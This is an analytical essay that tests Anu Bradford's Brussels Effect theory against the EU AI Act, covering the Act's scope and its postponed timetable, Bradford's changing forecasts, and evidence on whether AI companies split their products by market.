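# Anu Bradford on whether the EU AI Act will set global AI rules

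## The Brussels Effect and what the AI Act covers

The Brussels Effect is the European Union's ability to shape rules and products around the world by regulating its own market, without treaties or coercion. The name comes from Anu Bradford, a Columbia Law School professor who directs the school's European Legal Studies Center. Her publications include the 2012 article *The Brussels Effect*, a 2020 book of the same name, and *Digital Empires* (2023), on the global contest to regulate technology (Bradford, 2026).

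In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a law on artificial intelligence that applies across most of the economy. People disagree about whether companies and governments elsewhere will follow it. Bradford's theory is a good place to start because it gives a fairly exact list of the conditions required for that to happen.

### What the term means

In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU exports its standards "without the need to use international institutions or seek other nations' cooperation". Bradford (2014) explained the mechanism in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of that article. A foreign company that wants to sell in Europe must meet European rules or give up the market, which few can afford to do. Once the company has redesigned its product, making one version for the whole world may cost less than making several. If so, it sells the European version everywhere,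 even though the EU doesn't require this and the company would often have preferred a laxer rule.

The Brussels Effect builds on the "California Effect", the political scientist David Vogel's term for the way California's strict consumer and environmental rules can become the standard for other American states. Vogel explained this by market size and economies of scale. Bradford thought these could not explain why the EU sets global standards when other large economies mostly do not, so she added more conditions.

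Extraterritorial reach, the de facto Brussels Effect and the de jure Brussels Effect are easy to confuse. Extraterritorial reach is the legal duty that an EU law places on companies based outside the EU. A Texas firm with customers in France must obey EU law on its French sales, but that alone is not a Brussels Effect. The de facto Brussels Effect begins when the firm chooses to give its Texas customers the European version too, because one standard is cheaper than two. The de jure Brussels Effect occurs when countries outside the EU adopt laws modelled on EU law.

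In Bradford's account, company behaviour usually changes before foreign law does. An exporter that has already paid to meet the European standard has a reason to lobby its own government for the same rule, because domestic rivals that do not export still follow a laxer one. But legislators can also copy a European law for other reasons, and Bradford treats diplomacy, trade conditions and sanctions as separate routes to the same result. A foreign statute that resembles an EU one is therefore weak evidence for her market mechanism until someone shows how it came about. The de facto effect requires no change in foreign law, and much of her 2014 article is about industries that follow European rules while other governments keep their own.

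### The five conditions

A company that faces a new EU rule must decide whether to stay in the European market and, if it stays, whether to run one version of its product or two. Four of Bradford's conditions mainly affect whether it stays. The last, non-divisibility, determines how many versions it runs, and Bradford says explicitly that without it the EU can regulate foreign companies but cannot make its standard global.

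The first condition for the Brussels Effect is market size. A company's response to an EU rule depends less on the absolute size of the European economy than on how much the company sells there compared with what it sells at home or could sell elsewhere, weighed against the cost of adjusting. If the European share is small, the company ignores the rule or leaves. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so its rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals hardly affected them, while Japanese and Korean makers with a strong European business adapted. Bradford puts the EU's 2014 GDP at about $17 trillion, ahead of the United States, and its number of consumers at 500 million. Both figures are out of date, since the United Kingdom has left the EU and the American economy is now clearly larger.

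To set global rules, a jurisdiction with a big market also needs regulatory capacity, by which Bradford means institutions with the expertise to write rules and the power to enforce them, including by shutting companies out of the market. Without it, companies can ignore the rules. The EU's capacity is uneven because it depends on which powers the member states have handed over. It is strong on trade, competition and the single market, and weak on corporate taxation and foreign policy.

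The EU must also want strict rules. A product that meets the strictest standard will usually meet the laxer ones, so a company that wants a single global version builds to the strictest. If another government is stricter than the EU, companies will follow that government's rule globally instead. Bradford notes that the United States held this position in consumer and environmental regulation until the 1980s. If two governments are each stricter on a different point, she expects companies to end up with a combination tougher than either government asked for. But if one government requires what another forbids, no single version can comply with both.

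The rule's target also matters. An inelastic target is one that cannot easily move away to escape regulation, and the standard example is consumers who live in the EU. Capital can move more easily. If the EU taxed financial transactions heavily, traders could do their business in another financial centre, where the rule would no longer reach them.

The remaining condition is non-divisibility, which means that a company cannot, or cannot cheaply, make one version for the EU and another for everyone else. When this condition fails, the company follows European law in Europe and changes nothing elsewhere. Bradford's clearest example is employment, where a multinational can give its European staff European wages and holidays without changing the terms for its workers in other countries.

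She distinguishes three kinds:

- Legal non-divisibility arises when the law itself allows only one outcome. Two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so when the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal was dead worldwide, although the American authorities had cleared it.
- Technical non-divisibility arises when a company cannot separate its European operations from the rest. In 2014 Bradford's example was Google, which had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe.
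- Economic non-divisibility arises when separation is possible but costs more than it saves, usually because a single production process is cheaper to run.

Bradford admits that the boundary between technical and economic non-divisibility is blurry. She also concedes that technical non-divisibility may not last, because it gives companies a reason to invent ways of dividing the product. This concession matters a good deal for software. Legislators can choose how strict a rule is and whom it targets, but they have little say in whether a company can sell different versions of a product in different markets, which depends on technology and on how companies run their business.

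### The example of data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, is probably the most familiar case of the Brussels Effect in technology. It has applied since May 2018 and covers companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

Some companies went further than this required. In a clear example of the de facto Brussels Effect, Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would give its consumer customers worldwide the main rights that the GDPR gives Europeans, including the rights to see, correct and delete their data and to take it elsewhere.

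Facebook's response was more mixed. It promised the same privacy controls everywhere, but it also moved roughly 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American company. The GDPR also governs data that a company established in the EU handles about people elsewhere, so these users could have relied on it under the old terms. Under the new terms, they had the privacy controls without the European legal rights behind them, such as the right to complain to the Irish regulator. Once Facebook had built the controls, it could easily offer them to everyone. Its legal liability, however, was quite divisible, and Facebook split it with little more than new terms of service.

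The GDPR has also had a de jure effect. Brazil passed a general data protection law in 2018 that follows it closely. In the United States, according to a Cato Institute review of Bradford's 2020 book, technology firms went from worrying about the GDPR's costs to lobbying Congress to use it as a template. Her theory predicts this sequence, though Congress had passed no such law when the book came out. The review overstates the GDPR's reach when it describes these firms as forced to comply globally, because they remained free to treat most of their customers outside Europe differently, and Facebook used some of that freedom.

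### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached an informal deal in December 2023. The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, though most of its duties were to apply later. The European Parliament's briefing on the finished law, *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), calls it the world's first binding "horizontal" AI regulation, meaning one that applies across sectors.

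The Act imposes stricter duties on riskier AI systems and bans the riskiest uses. The European Commission's examples of banned uses include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and systems that infer a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions.

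The Act's next category after the bans is high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell if they meet a long list of requirements. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must manage its risks, use training data of adequate quality, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and put the system through a conformity assessment. After the sale, the developer must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents.

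The Act's transparency duties also apply to lower-risk systems. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect.

During the negotiations, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can serve many uses and include the models behind chatbots. Every provider of such a model has some basic duties, mainly to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also test for and reduce serious dangers, report incidents and secure the model against theft. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

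The fines depend on a company's annual turnover worldwide, not only in Europe. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of that turnover for breaking a ban, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, including those on general-purpose models. For large companies, the limit is whichever figure is higher.

### Which foreign companies come under it

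Article 2 of the AI Act determines who has to comply. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has the current wording on the *Article 2* page of its reference site on the Act. A company outside the EU can come under the Act in two main ways.

One way a company can come under the Act is by placing an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or putting a system into service there, wherever its offices are. An American company that offers a chatbot to people in Spain is a provider under the Act, just as a Spanish company would be.

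The Act can also apply to the companies that supply and operate a system when its output is used in the EU, even if both companies are elsewhere. Suppose a recruitment firm in Ohio runs a ranking tool on its own servers there and sends the results to an employer in Berlin. The firm comes under the Act because the employer uses the ranking in Germany.

Article 2 of the Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. It excludes systems under free and open-source licences too, unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency duties.

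The Act reaches far beyond the EU, but it falls well short of a global standard. If the Ohio firm ranks candidates for an employer in Cleveland, and nobody in the EU uses the result, the Act imposes no requirements on the firm. The firm would change how it treats the Cleveland employer only if its own calculation of costs favored doing so, and Bradford's fifth condition concerns that calculation.

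### The timetable after the postponement

Most of the high-risk duties in the original Act would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. The Council of the EU gave final approval to the amending law, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 June 2026, according to its *Timeline*. The law entered into force on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists the dates as follows.

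| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time for older generative systems to mark their output |
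| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply and the national authorities meant to supervise them. The amendment left the two routes in Article 2 unchanged, but it loosened some duties and moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the separate law on machine safety.

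As of December 2026, the AI Act's bans, transparency duties and rules on general-purpose models apply, but its duties for high-risk systems do not. Companies now adapting their hiring or credit-scoring tools to those duties are preparing for rules that do not yet bind them. A high-risk system that is lawfully on the European market before its deadline will be exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

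## What Bradford has predicted for AI, and why

Bradford developed her theory using the examples of cars, mergers and personal data, and turned to AI only later. Her 2020 book came out more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Her list of publications includes the 2020 essays *How Europe Rules the Digital Economy* and *The Brussels Effect Comes to Big Tech*. She gave a talk on European AI developments in November 2020, and in May 2021, a few weeks after the Commission's proposal, she appeared on a Fortune podcast called *Inside Europe's Groundbreaking A.I. Regulations*. The part of her early work that matters most for AI is probably her 2014 concession that companies have a reason to invent ways of dividing a product that looks indivisible.

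In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made an early and detailed attempt to apply Bradford's theory to the draft AI Act. They thought both a de facto and a de jure effect were likely, according to the summary in AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026). Bradford's own forecasts about AI companies, at least those specific enough to check, begin in June 2023.

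### The 2023 essay and the training-data claim

On 27 June 2023 Bradford published *The Race to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* in Foreign Affairs. ChatGPT was seven months old, and European lawmakers had just passed their draft of the AI Act. Most of the essay is about whether other governments would choose the American, Chinese or European approach. The American model is market-driven and leaves most decisions to companies. The Chinese model is state-driven, and it promotes technology while also using it for political control. The European model is rights-driven and puts the protection of individuals first.

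She then argued that the EU might shape AI even if no other government copied its law, because technology companies often apply European rules across their global business. She made a fairly careful claim that is hard to disagree with, writing that Europe "may well have a hand" in shaping AI regulation abroad.

Her example was much less careful. She wrote that developers who want to train their algorithms on European data "will be bound by the EU's AI Act even beyond the EU's borders". To avoid this, they would have to develop entirely new algorithms without that data.

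This is mistaken, because the origin of the training data doesn't affect whether the Act applies. Both routes in Article 2 depend on where a company sells its product or where people use the output. If a developer in Texas trains a model on millions of French web pages and sells it only to American hospitals, which use its output only in America, the Act imposes nothing on that developer. If a competitor trains on no European data but sells its model in Paris, the Act applies to it in full. Retraining without European data would change neither company's position. The Commission's 2021 proposal already tied the Act's scope to the European market and the use of output there, so a late change in the text can't explain the mistake.

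Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, comes closest to supporting Bradford's claim. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. According to Recital 106, this applies wherever the training took place. If the Texas developer sells its model in Paris after all, it is accountable for how it treated those opt-outs when it trained the model in Texas.

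That long reach could matter outside Europe, because a company that respects the opt-outs in its only training run has respected them for its American customers too. But the duty applies only if the company decides to sell in the EU. It also concerns copyright, and most of the Act's other duties aren't tied to training data in this way. Bradford described this narrower duty accurately two years later, when answering a question after a talk to the scholarly publishing industry. In *Platform Strategies 2025 Closing Keynote*, Bradford (2025) explained that developers who rely on the EU's text mining exception are responsible for finding out who has opted out.

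Her 2023 claim fits data protection law better. The GDPR can cover a foreign company just because it monitors people in the EU, so a developer that gathers Europeans' posts to train a model might have duties under it without entering the European market. The data must still be personal, and the company must have one of the links to the EU that the GDPR specifies, such as this monitoring, so European origin alone isn't enough. The claim resembles Bradford's 2014 example of Google, which had trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe, and she may have carried the reasoning over from privacy to AI.

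The mistake matters to Bradford's argument. Large models learn from huge collections of text, and it would be hard to keep everything European out of them. If training on European data were enough to trigger the Act, the EU would bind most leading developers everywhere by law, and nobody would need a theory of voluntary compliance. Without the training-data claim, Bradford has to show that companies would choose to apply European rules to customers whom the Act doesn't protect.

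### Altman's threat to leave

Bradford gives a second example in the same essay, which she called "telling". In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, threatened to pull ChatGPT out of the EU because of the coming rules. He withdrew the threat within days, after sharp criticism from European lawmakers.

The episode is some evidence that OpenAI wanted to stay in Europe, but it isn't very strong because the Act was still a draft. Altman did not yet know what compliance would cost, and he could still lobby for softer terms. Taking back the threat also didn't prevent OpenAI from leaving later if the final text turned out to be unbearable.

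OpenAI's decision to back down is evidence about whether AI companies will accept European law in Europe, but not about how OpenAI will treat customers elsewhere. A company that planned to give Europeans a special version of ChatGPT and change nothing for Americans would have had the same reason to back down. A Brussels Effect also requires companies to follow European rules outside Europe.

Better evidence that the companies will stay came in 2025, when OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Bradford noted in her keynote that Meta was the exception among the leading American technology companies. Meta's refusal wasn't an exit either, since the code is voluntary. In May 2026, Bradford was working on a paper with Eileen Li called *Regulating Tech Giants in the Shadow of Exit*.

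### The cost of retraining

Bradford gave her most explicit reason for expecting a Brussels Effect in AI in December 2023, when EU negotiators reached their deal on the Act. She told the Associated Press that AI companies would likely extend some of their European obligations outside the continent because it is "not efficient to re-train separate models for different markets", according to the version of the story Michigan Public carried as *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023). The words "likely" and "some" come from the reporter's paraphrase, so they may not convey exactly how confident she was. Still, this forecast about AI companies is firmer than the general part of the Foreign Affairs essay.

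Bradford's reason is plausible for rules that a company has to satisfy during training. Training a leading model is very expensive, so a company would be reluctant to do it twice just so that one copy could respect European copyright opt-outs and the other could ignore them. But a provider can tell users that they are talking to a machine, write documentation for a regulator or report a serious incident without retraining anything, and it could do so only in Europe. So even if Bradford is right about retraining, her argument gives a reason to expect only part of the Act to spread. Her forecast allows for that, since it was about "some" obligations, but she didn't say which ones.

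Her book *Digital Empires* had appeared three months earlier, and she spent much of the following year presenting it. She explained its central idea in a March 2024 talk at the University of Notre Dame, recorded as *Ten Years Hence Artificial Intelligence Promise and Peril, Part 3*. In her account, America exports the private power of its technology companies, China exports digital infrastructure such as 5G networks and surveillance systems, and the EU exports regulation.

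Bradford's examples of companies that follow European rules worldwide were all from privacy. She said that Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft use the GDPR as their global privacy regulation. This is too simple for Meta, because Facebook extended the privacy controls worldwide but not the legal rights. She brought up the AI Act in her prepared remarks to make a different point, that scrapping it would not suddenly produce European AI start-ups. Her main worry about the European model was weak enforcement.

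### More cautious statements in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Bradford returned to the question in a New York Times essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him*. She described how companies had extended the GDPR across their operations and wrote that the same phenomenon "could at least partly hold" for AI, which is a weaker claim than "likely". She also wrote that the larger hope of steering AI worldwide depended on Europe withstanding pressure from Washington, and from its own companies and politicians, to relax its rules.

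Her reasons had changed as well. The essay doesn't make the training-data claim or mention the cost of retraining. It says American developers must comply because they want access to the European market, which is consistent with what the Act provides. Bradford also suggested that by cooperating with the EU, companies could win users' trust, head off other regulatory trouble and "streamline their policies around the world". Saving some administrative work is a much weaker reason for a company to apply one policy worldwide than avoiding the cost of training a second model.

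By the time of the publishing-industry keynote, whose recording went online that October, Bradford treated the matter as undecided. She said the EU was trying to repeat with the AI Act what it had done with the GDPR, and the question was whether companies that comply with the Act "will also do so outside of the EU". She added that until quite recently she might have told the audience that this was Europe's hour. When asked which approach would win, she said that in many ways the Chinese model was winning, because trade and technology wars were making every government more state-driven.

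Bradford's 2026 statements are mostly about politics. In a February interview at an AI summit in India, reported by The American Bazaar (2026), she defended regulation and said that India could build its own model, but did not predict whether AI companies would follow European rules elsewhere. In May she discussed Europe's dependence on America and China on a podcast with Rosa Balfour, the director of Carnegie Europe, and Noah Barkin, an adviser at the research firm Rhodium Group (Balfour, Barkin and Bradford, 2026, *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?*). She said that how politicised European regulation had become was "something I could not predict" when she wrote her books. The Trump administration was now tying the EU's technology rules to tariffs and even to security guarantees.

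Balfour then asked Bradford how she would reframe *The Brussels Effect* if she were writing it now. Bradford said she still defended the regulations and was open to simplifying them, then explained why Europe has so few large technology companies. She didn't say whether she still expected the AI Act to change what companies do in the rest of the world.

Bradford probably still thinks her theory applies to AI. She has never withdrawn the forecast, and the difference between a remark to a news agency and a sentence in an opinion essay is weak evidence that she has changed her mind. She has voiced doubts about whether the EU will keep its rules and enforce them, but she hasn't said that it is easier than she thought for companies to make separate versions of AI products for different markets. She seems to have become more cautious about European politics without changing her view of the economic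 mechanism.

Bradford's 2025 essay omits her two arguments specific to AI, the training-data claim and the cost of retraining. She may have dropped them for lack of space, but the remaining argument is mainly an analogy with the GDPR.

### The argument as a set of premises

Bradford has not set out her case for AI as a formal argument. Put together from these statements, it runs roughly as follows:

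1. AI companies need the European market.
2. They cannot escape European rules by moving elsewhere.
3. Making separate models for separate markets costs too much.
4. So AI companies will apply European rules well beyond Europe.

Bradford's most developed argument is that companies need the EU market. The EU is large and rich, and she thinks very few global companies can afford to stay away. In her edited remarks from the May 2026 debate, published as *Can Europe Compete with the United States and China?* (Barkin and Bradford, 2026), she added that many American technology giants earn 20 to 25 percent of their annual revenue in the EU.

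That is a lot of money to give up, but the figure covers everything these companies sell. A company that kept one AI model out of Europe would lose only the revenue that depended on that model. Bradford's 2014 test of market size requires a company's European share of sales and its cost of adjusting, and she gives neither for any AI developer. She also says the dependence is mutual. Europeans rely on American cloud services and AI, so a threat to leave would hurt them too, which gives the companies some bargaining power that an exporter of toys or chemicals would lack.

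Bradford mostly assumes that companies can't escape EU rules by moving, and the Act supports this assumption better than her own argument does. Article 2 covers any developer that sells to Europeans, wherever its offices, servers and researchers are. *EU AI Act*, from Privacy Laws & Business, identifies two provisions in the Act that extend EU jurisdiction abroad, and rightly separates them from the voluntary adoption that Bradford's theory is about.

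The conclusion also depends on two conditions that aren't on the list. European rules must stay stricter than everyone else's, and companies must expect them to last. In August 2025 Bradford wrote that Europe had been adamant that the AI Act was not up for negotiation. Less than a year later, the EU postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Its official reasons were practical, so the delay was not necessarily the surrender to Washington that she feared. Still, it gives companies a good reason to wait before rebuilding global products around those duties.

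Bradford has offered the least support for her last premise, that separate models are costly. Without it, her forecast is only that AI companies will obey EU law in Europe. Her only direct support for it is one sentence to a news agency, and the rest is the comparison with privacy. She once conceded that companies will look for ways to divide a product, and software developers are unusually well placed to do so, but she does not address that concession in either the 2023 or the 2025 essay.

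## Whether AI products can be kept separate for Europe

Bradford's remark about the cost of retraining applies to only one way of keeping products separate, and usually an expensive one. A company that sells AI in Europe can follow the AI Act everywhere, follow it only in Europe, or leave the European market. Its choice depends on what each option costs, and it can follow some of the Act's duties everywhere and others only in Europe.

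### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, complying with a new EU rule costs a company €40 million a year. Running a separate European version adds €60 million, because the company has to build, test and update two products. Applying the rule to customers elsewhere instead adds €20 million, including any sales lost because those customers preferred the old version. Leaving Europe would cost €300 million a year in lost profit.

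If one global standard costs a company 60, a separate version for Europe costs 100, and leaving the European market costs 300, the company will apply the European rule everywhere because that costs least. This is the de facto Brussels Effect.

If the company can satisfy the rule by checking where each user is and switching off a feature for Europeans, the cost of separation falls from 60 to 5. A split then costs only 45, so the company's other customers keep the old version. If separation again costs 60 but compliance costs 350, both ways of staying in Europe cost more than 300, so the company leaves.

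| Choice | Original costs | With a cheap location filter | With very costly compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global standard | 60 | 60 | 370 |
| Separate European version | 100 | 45 | 410 |
| Leave Europe | 300 | 300 | 300 |

A company that stays in Europe pays the same cost of compliance whether it sells one version of its product everywhere or a separate version in Europe. That cost can make it leave Europe, but doesn't affect which option it chooses if it stays. The choice depends on whether keeping the versions separate costs more than applying the European rule abroad. Bradford's best evidence, the size of the European market, helps explain why a company would stay, but doesn't show which of these costs is higher.

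Applying the rule abroad could even save money if foreign customers took European compliance as a sign of quality. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this might happen with sensitive products such as legal software.

### Early changes, late changes and paperwork

Siegmann and Anderljung made much the same comparison in their 2022 forecast, using the Commission's 2021 proposal. They broke Bradford's conditions into smaller parts and went through the draft's requirements and the industries these would affect, with EU law on data protection, product liability and product safety as precedents. Their conclusions are reasoned judgments, and they did not estimate what separation would cost any particular company. The draft also had no rules for general-purpose models.

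Their most useful idea is "early forking", which means splitting a product into two versions near the start of development. A developer typically collects data, trains a model, adjusts it for a particular use and then adds an interface. If an EU rule requires a change near the start, such as different training data, a developer that wants two versions has to do most of the later work twice. If the developer can meet the rule near the end, the two versions share almost everything. Tesla made a late change when it cut back Autopilot in Europe through a software update, to comply with revised rules on driver assistance, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

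A company that offers a separate version for Europe also has to know which customers are European. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to be cheap, because a good-faith check of a user's internet address would probably be enough. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, later made a similar point against Bradford in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (2025), arguing that technical advances may be making it easier for companies to offer different versions in different places. He accepted that some technology companies have applied European standards worldwide, but doubted that the effect reaches as far as Bradford thinks.

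In 2000, a French court objected to the sale of Nazi memorabilia through Yahoo. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Illusion of Tech Exit* (2025) recounts that Yahoo's founder Jerry Yang called the idea of filtering users by nationality "very naïve". Yahoo removed the items under threat of fines. With current technology, a company in the same position could hide the listing from French users and leave it up for Americans. Bradford allowed for this kind of technological change in 2014.

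Companies can't use a location filter to meet duties that apply during training, because the filter can't undo what a model has already learned. They don't need a filter for paperwork, because it doesn't change the product.

Some paperwork could still have effects abroad. The Act requires a public summary of training content, which people outside Europe can also use. Risk management might also uncover faults that a company then fixes for everyone. Siegmann and Anderljung thought American courts could add to the pressure to fix faults everywhere, since a company that found a fault in its European product would have good reason to suspect the same fault elsewhere. They noted that this might instead push companies to separate their products further.

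Chatbot notices are a harder case because companies can show them to everyone or only to Europeans at little cost. Alex Engler published a sector-by-sector forecast two months before Siegmann and Anderljung, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022). He expected most websites to tell all their visitors that they were talking to a machine, because building a separate chatbot for Europeans would hardly be worthwhile. He was less sure about phone apps, which companies often already adapt to each country. Siegmann and Anderljung were more doubtful than Engler about websites, since a site can show the notice only to visitors with European IP addresses. With costs this low, the outcome probably depends on whether customers like the notice.

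### Four kinds of product

Bradford's argument about training costs is strongest for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung cited an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and leading models now cost far more. But even if that cost leads developers to respect European copyright opt-outs in every model they sell, outside Europe this would mainly benefit authors and publishers, and users might see no difference.

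Developers can make most other changes to a general-purpose model after training it. They can adjust the model with a relatively small amount of extra data, or filter its answers, for much less than it would cost to train it again. Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast for these models therefore depends on whether compliance would require changes to the original training.

A developer can also keep selling its model in Europe but avoid the high-risk duties by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms of service. In 2022 OpenAI's guidelines already barred customers from using GPT-3 to help decide who gets credit, a job or housing.

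Whether a hiring tool can be kept separate for Europe depends largely on how it is built. Engler gave LinkedIn as an example of a product that is hard to divide, because its algorithms for recommending candidates learn from a network of users that crosses borders. If LinkedIn had to change how it builds those algorithms for Europe, it would probably change them for everyone. But a firm that builds separate models to screen CVs for each employer, often in different languages, could follow the Act only for its European clients. Engler expected such a firm to follow only some of the rules elsewhere. It might keep automatic logs, since these cost little once they exist, but skip expensive work such as human oversight and careful testing.

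Extending human oversight beyond Europe is expensive because much of its cost rises with the number of customers. Siegmann and Anderljung's sources estimate that the EU accounts for roughly 15 to 22 percent of the world AI market. If a hiring company's sales follow that pattern, about four-fifths of its customers are outside the EU, and extending human oversight to all of them could cost several times as much as providing it in Europe. The 20 in the worked example would then be much larger.

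The draft also required the data for high-risk systems to reflect the place where people would use those systems. A strict reading would push companies towards separate European models, which would give them less reason to apply European rules to their other models. Siegmann and Anderljung were unsure about hiring tools overall, but thought international platforms such as LinkedIn were likely to have one standard. That seems right, so a Brussels Effect could reach LinkedIn's users in Chicago without reaching people whose applications go through a local screening tool.

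Bradford's argument is stronger for AI inside medical devices. Manufacturers must run studies to show that a device is safe and effective, and repeating them for a second version could be very costly. Siegmann and Anderljung found that companies tend to sell one device worldwide that meets both European and American requirements. Engler also expected a clear effect in regulated products, because factories save money by making one version, whereas code is much easier to vary. The software inside a device could still differ by region, as Tesla's does, but a different version of a medical device's software may need its own evidence.

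Engler doubted that the EU would write these rules alone. European standards bodies work closely with international ones, where foreign companies and governments have influence. The EU might therefore bring about a worldwide standard for AI in medical devices while others decide much of what it contains.

The case for the Act's global influence is weakest for practices banned only in the EU. Suppose a company sells call-centre software that infers employees' emotions from their voices. Since February 2025 it has had to switch that feature off for most European employers, which it can do cheaply. If it also removed the feature elsewhere, it would lose all its revenue from customers who may still buy it legally. For this reason, Siegmann and Anderljung expected most bans to change products only in the EU, although a ban might make a product disreputable abroad. They thought the draft Act's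 ban on subliminal manipulation might have wider effects if it forced social media companies to redesign their recommendation algorithms.

The two forecasts agree more than they disagree. Both predicted the largest effects for regulated products and international platforms, and little effect from the bans or from government uses of AI. Siegmann and Anderljung repeated the Commission's estimate that only 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market would be high-risk. Even if companies applied the high-risk duties to all such products worldwide, those duties would not cover most AI products.

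### What companies have done since 2024

Most leading Western developers have chosen to stay in Europe and comply through the code of practice for general-purpose models. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

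Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies signing the code could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits give companies a reason to sign that is unrelated to their customers outside Europe, so a signature is weak evidence that a company will treat Americans and Europeans alike.

Companies have also kept some products out of Europe, at least for a time. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported that 11 percent of the models, or about 40, reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7 percent in the United Kingdom. The GDPR accounted for most of the regulatory delays, and the researchers found no strong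 evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, linked the whole 11 percent to data protection rules. This probably overstates their effect, because the figure seems to include delays with other causes. The British figure still supports the finding about the AI Act. The United Kingdom has no equivalent law but kept data protection rules close to the GDPR when it left the EU, and companies delayed models there too.

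In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which can process images as well as text, from the EU and blamed unpredictable European regulation. Its main dispute with regulators at the time was over training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. Meta needed only a clause in the models' licence to exclude European developers. Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU the same year and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms.

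These delays count against the idea that AI products are technically indivisible. A company that releases a model in America but holds it back in Europe has separated the two markets, usually at little cost. But withholding a model is easier than maintaining a modified European version, so the delays don't show that a permanent split would be cheap. They also show that a company can leave Europe one product at a time, a more believable threat than Altman's 2023 threat to withdraw ChatGPT altogether. Bradford's paper with Eileen Li on exit may deal with this.

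The roughly 89 percent of models that reached the EU without delay are not evidence of a Brussels Effect either, since a company may release the same model everywhere because European law required no change to it. GovAI's data also end before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). GovAI's researchers warned that enforcing the AI Act could create new barriers.

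The best evidence for Bradford's view would be a company that changed how it treats customers outside Europe because of the AI Act. Clear public examples are hard to find. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but that the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act explicitly, in a supplementary document. This evidence is limited because companies wouldn't normally describe safety tests or technical documentation in a privacy policy, and because the duties for general-purpose models had applied for only about three months at the time.

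Privacy is a less complete precedent than Bradford's examples suggest. Siegmann and Anderljung cited a 2019 finding that 58 percent of popular websites offered Americans both the right to delete their data and the right to take it elsewhere. That is a substantial effect, but about two in five sites didn't offer both.

A company that meets the AI Act's standards worldwide may not be doing so because of the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published plans for testing their models for dangerous capabilities before the EU's code existed. California passed a law in 2018 that requires some bots to identify themselves, so a company may show a chatbot notice in America more because of that law than because of the AI Act.

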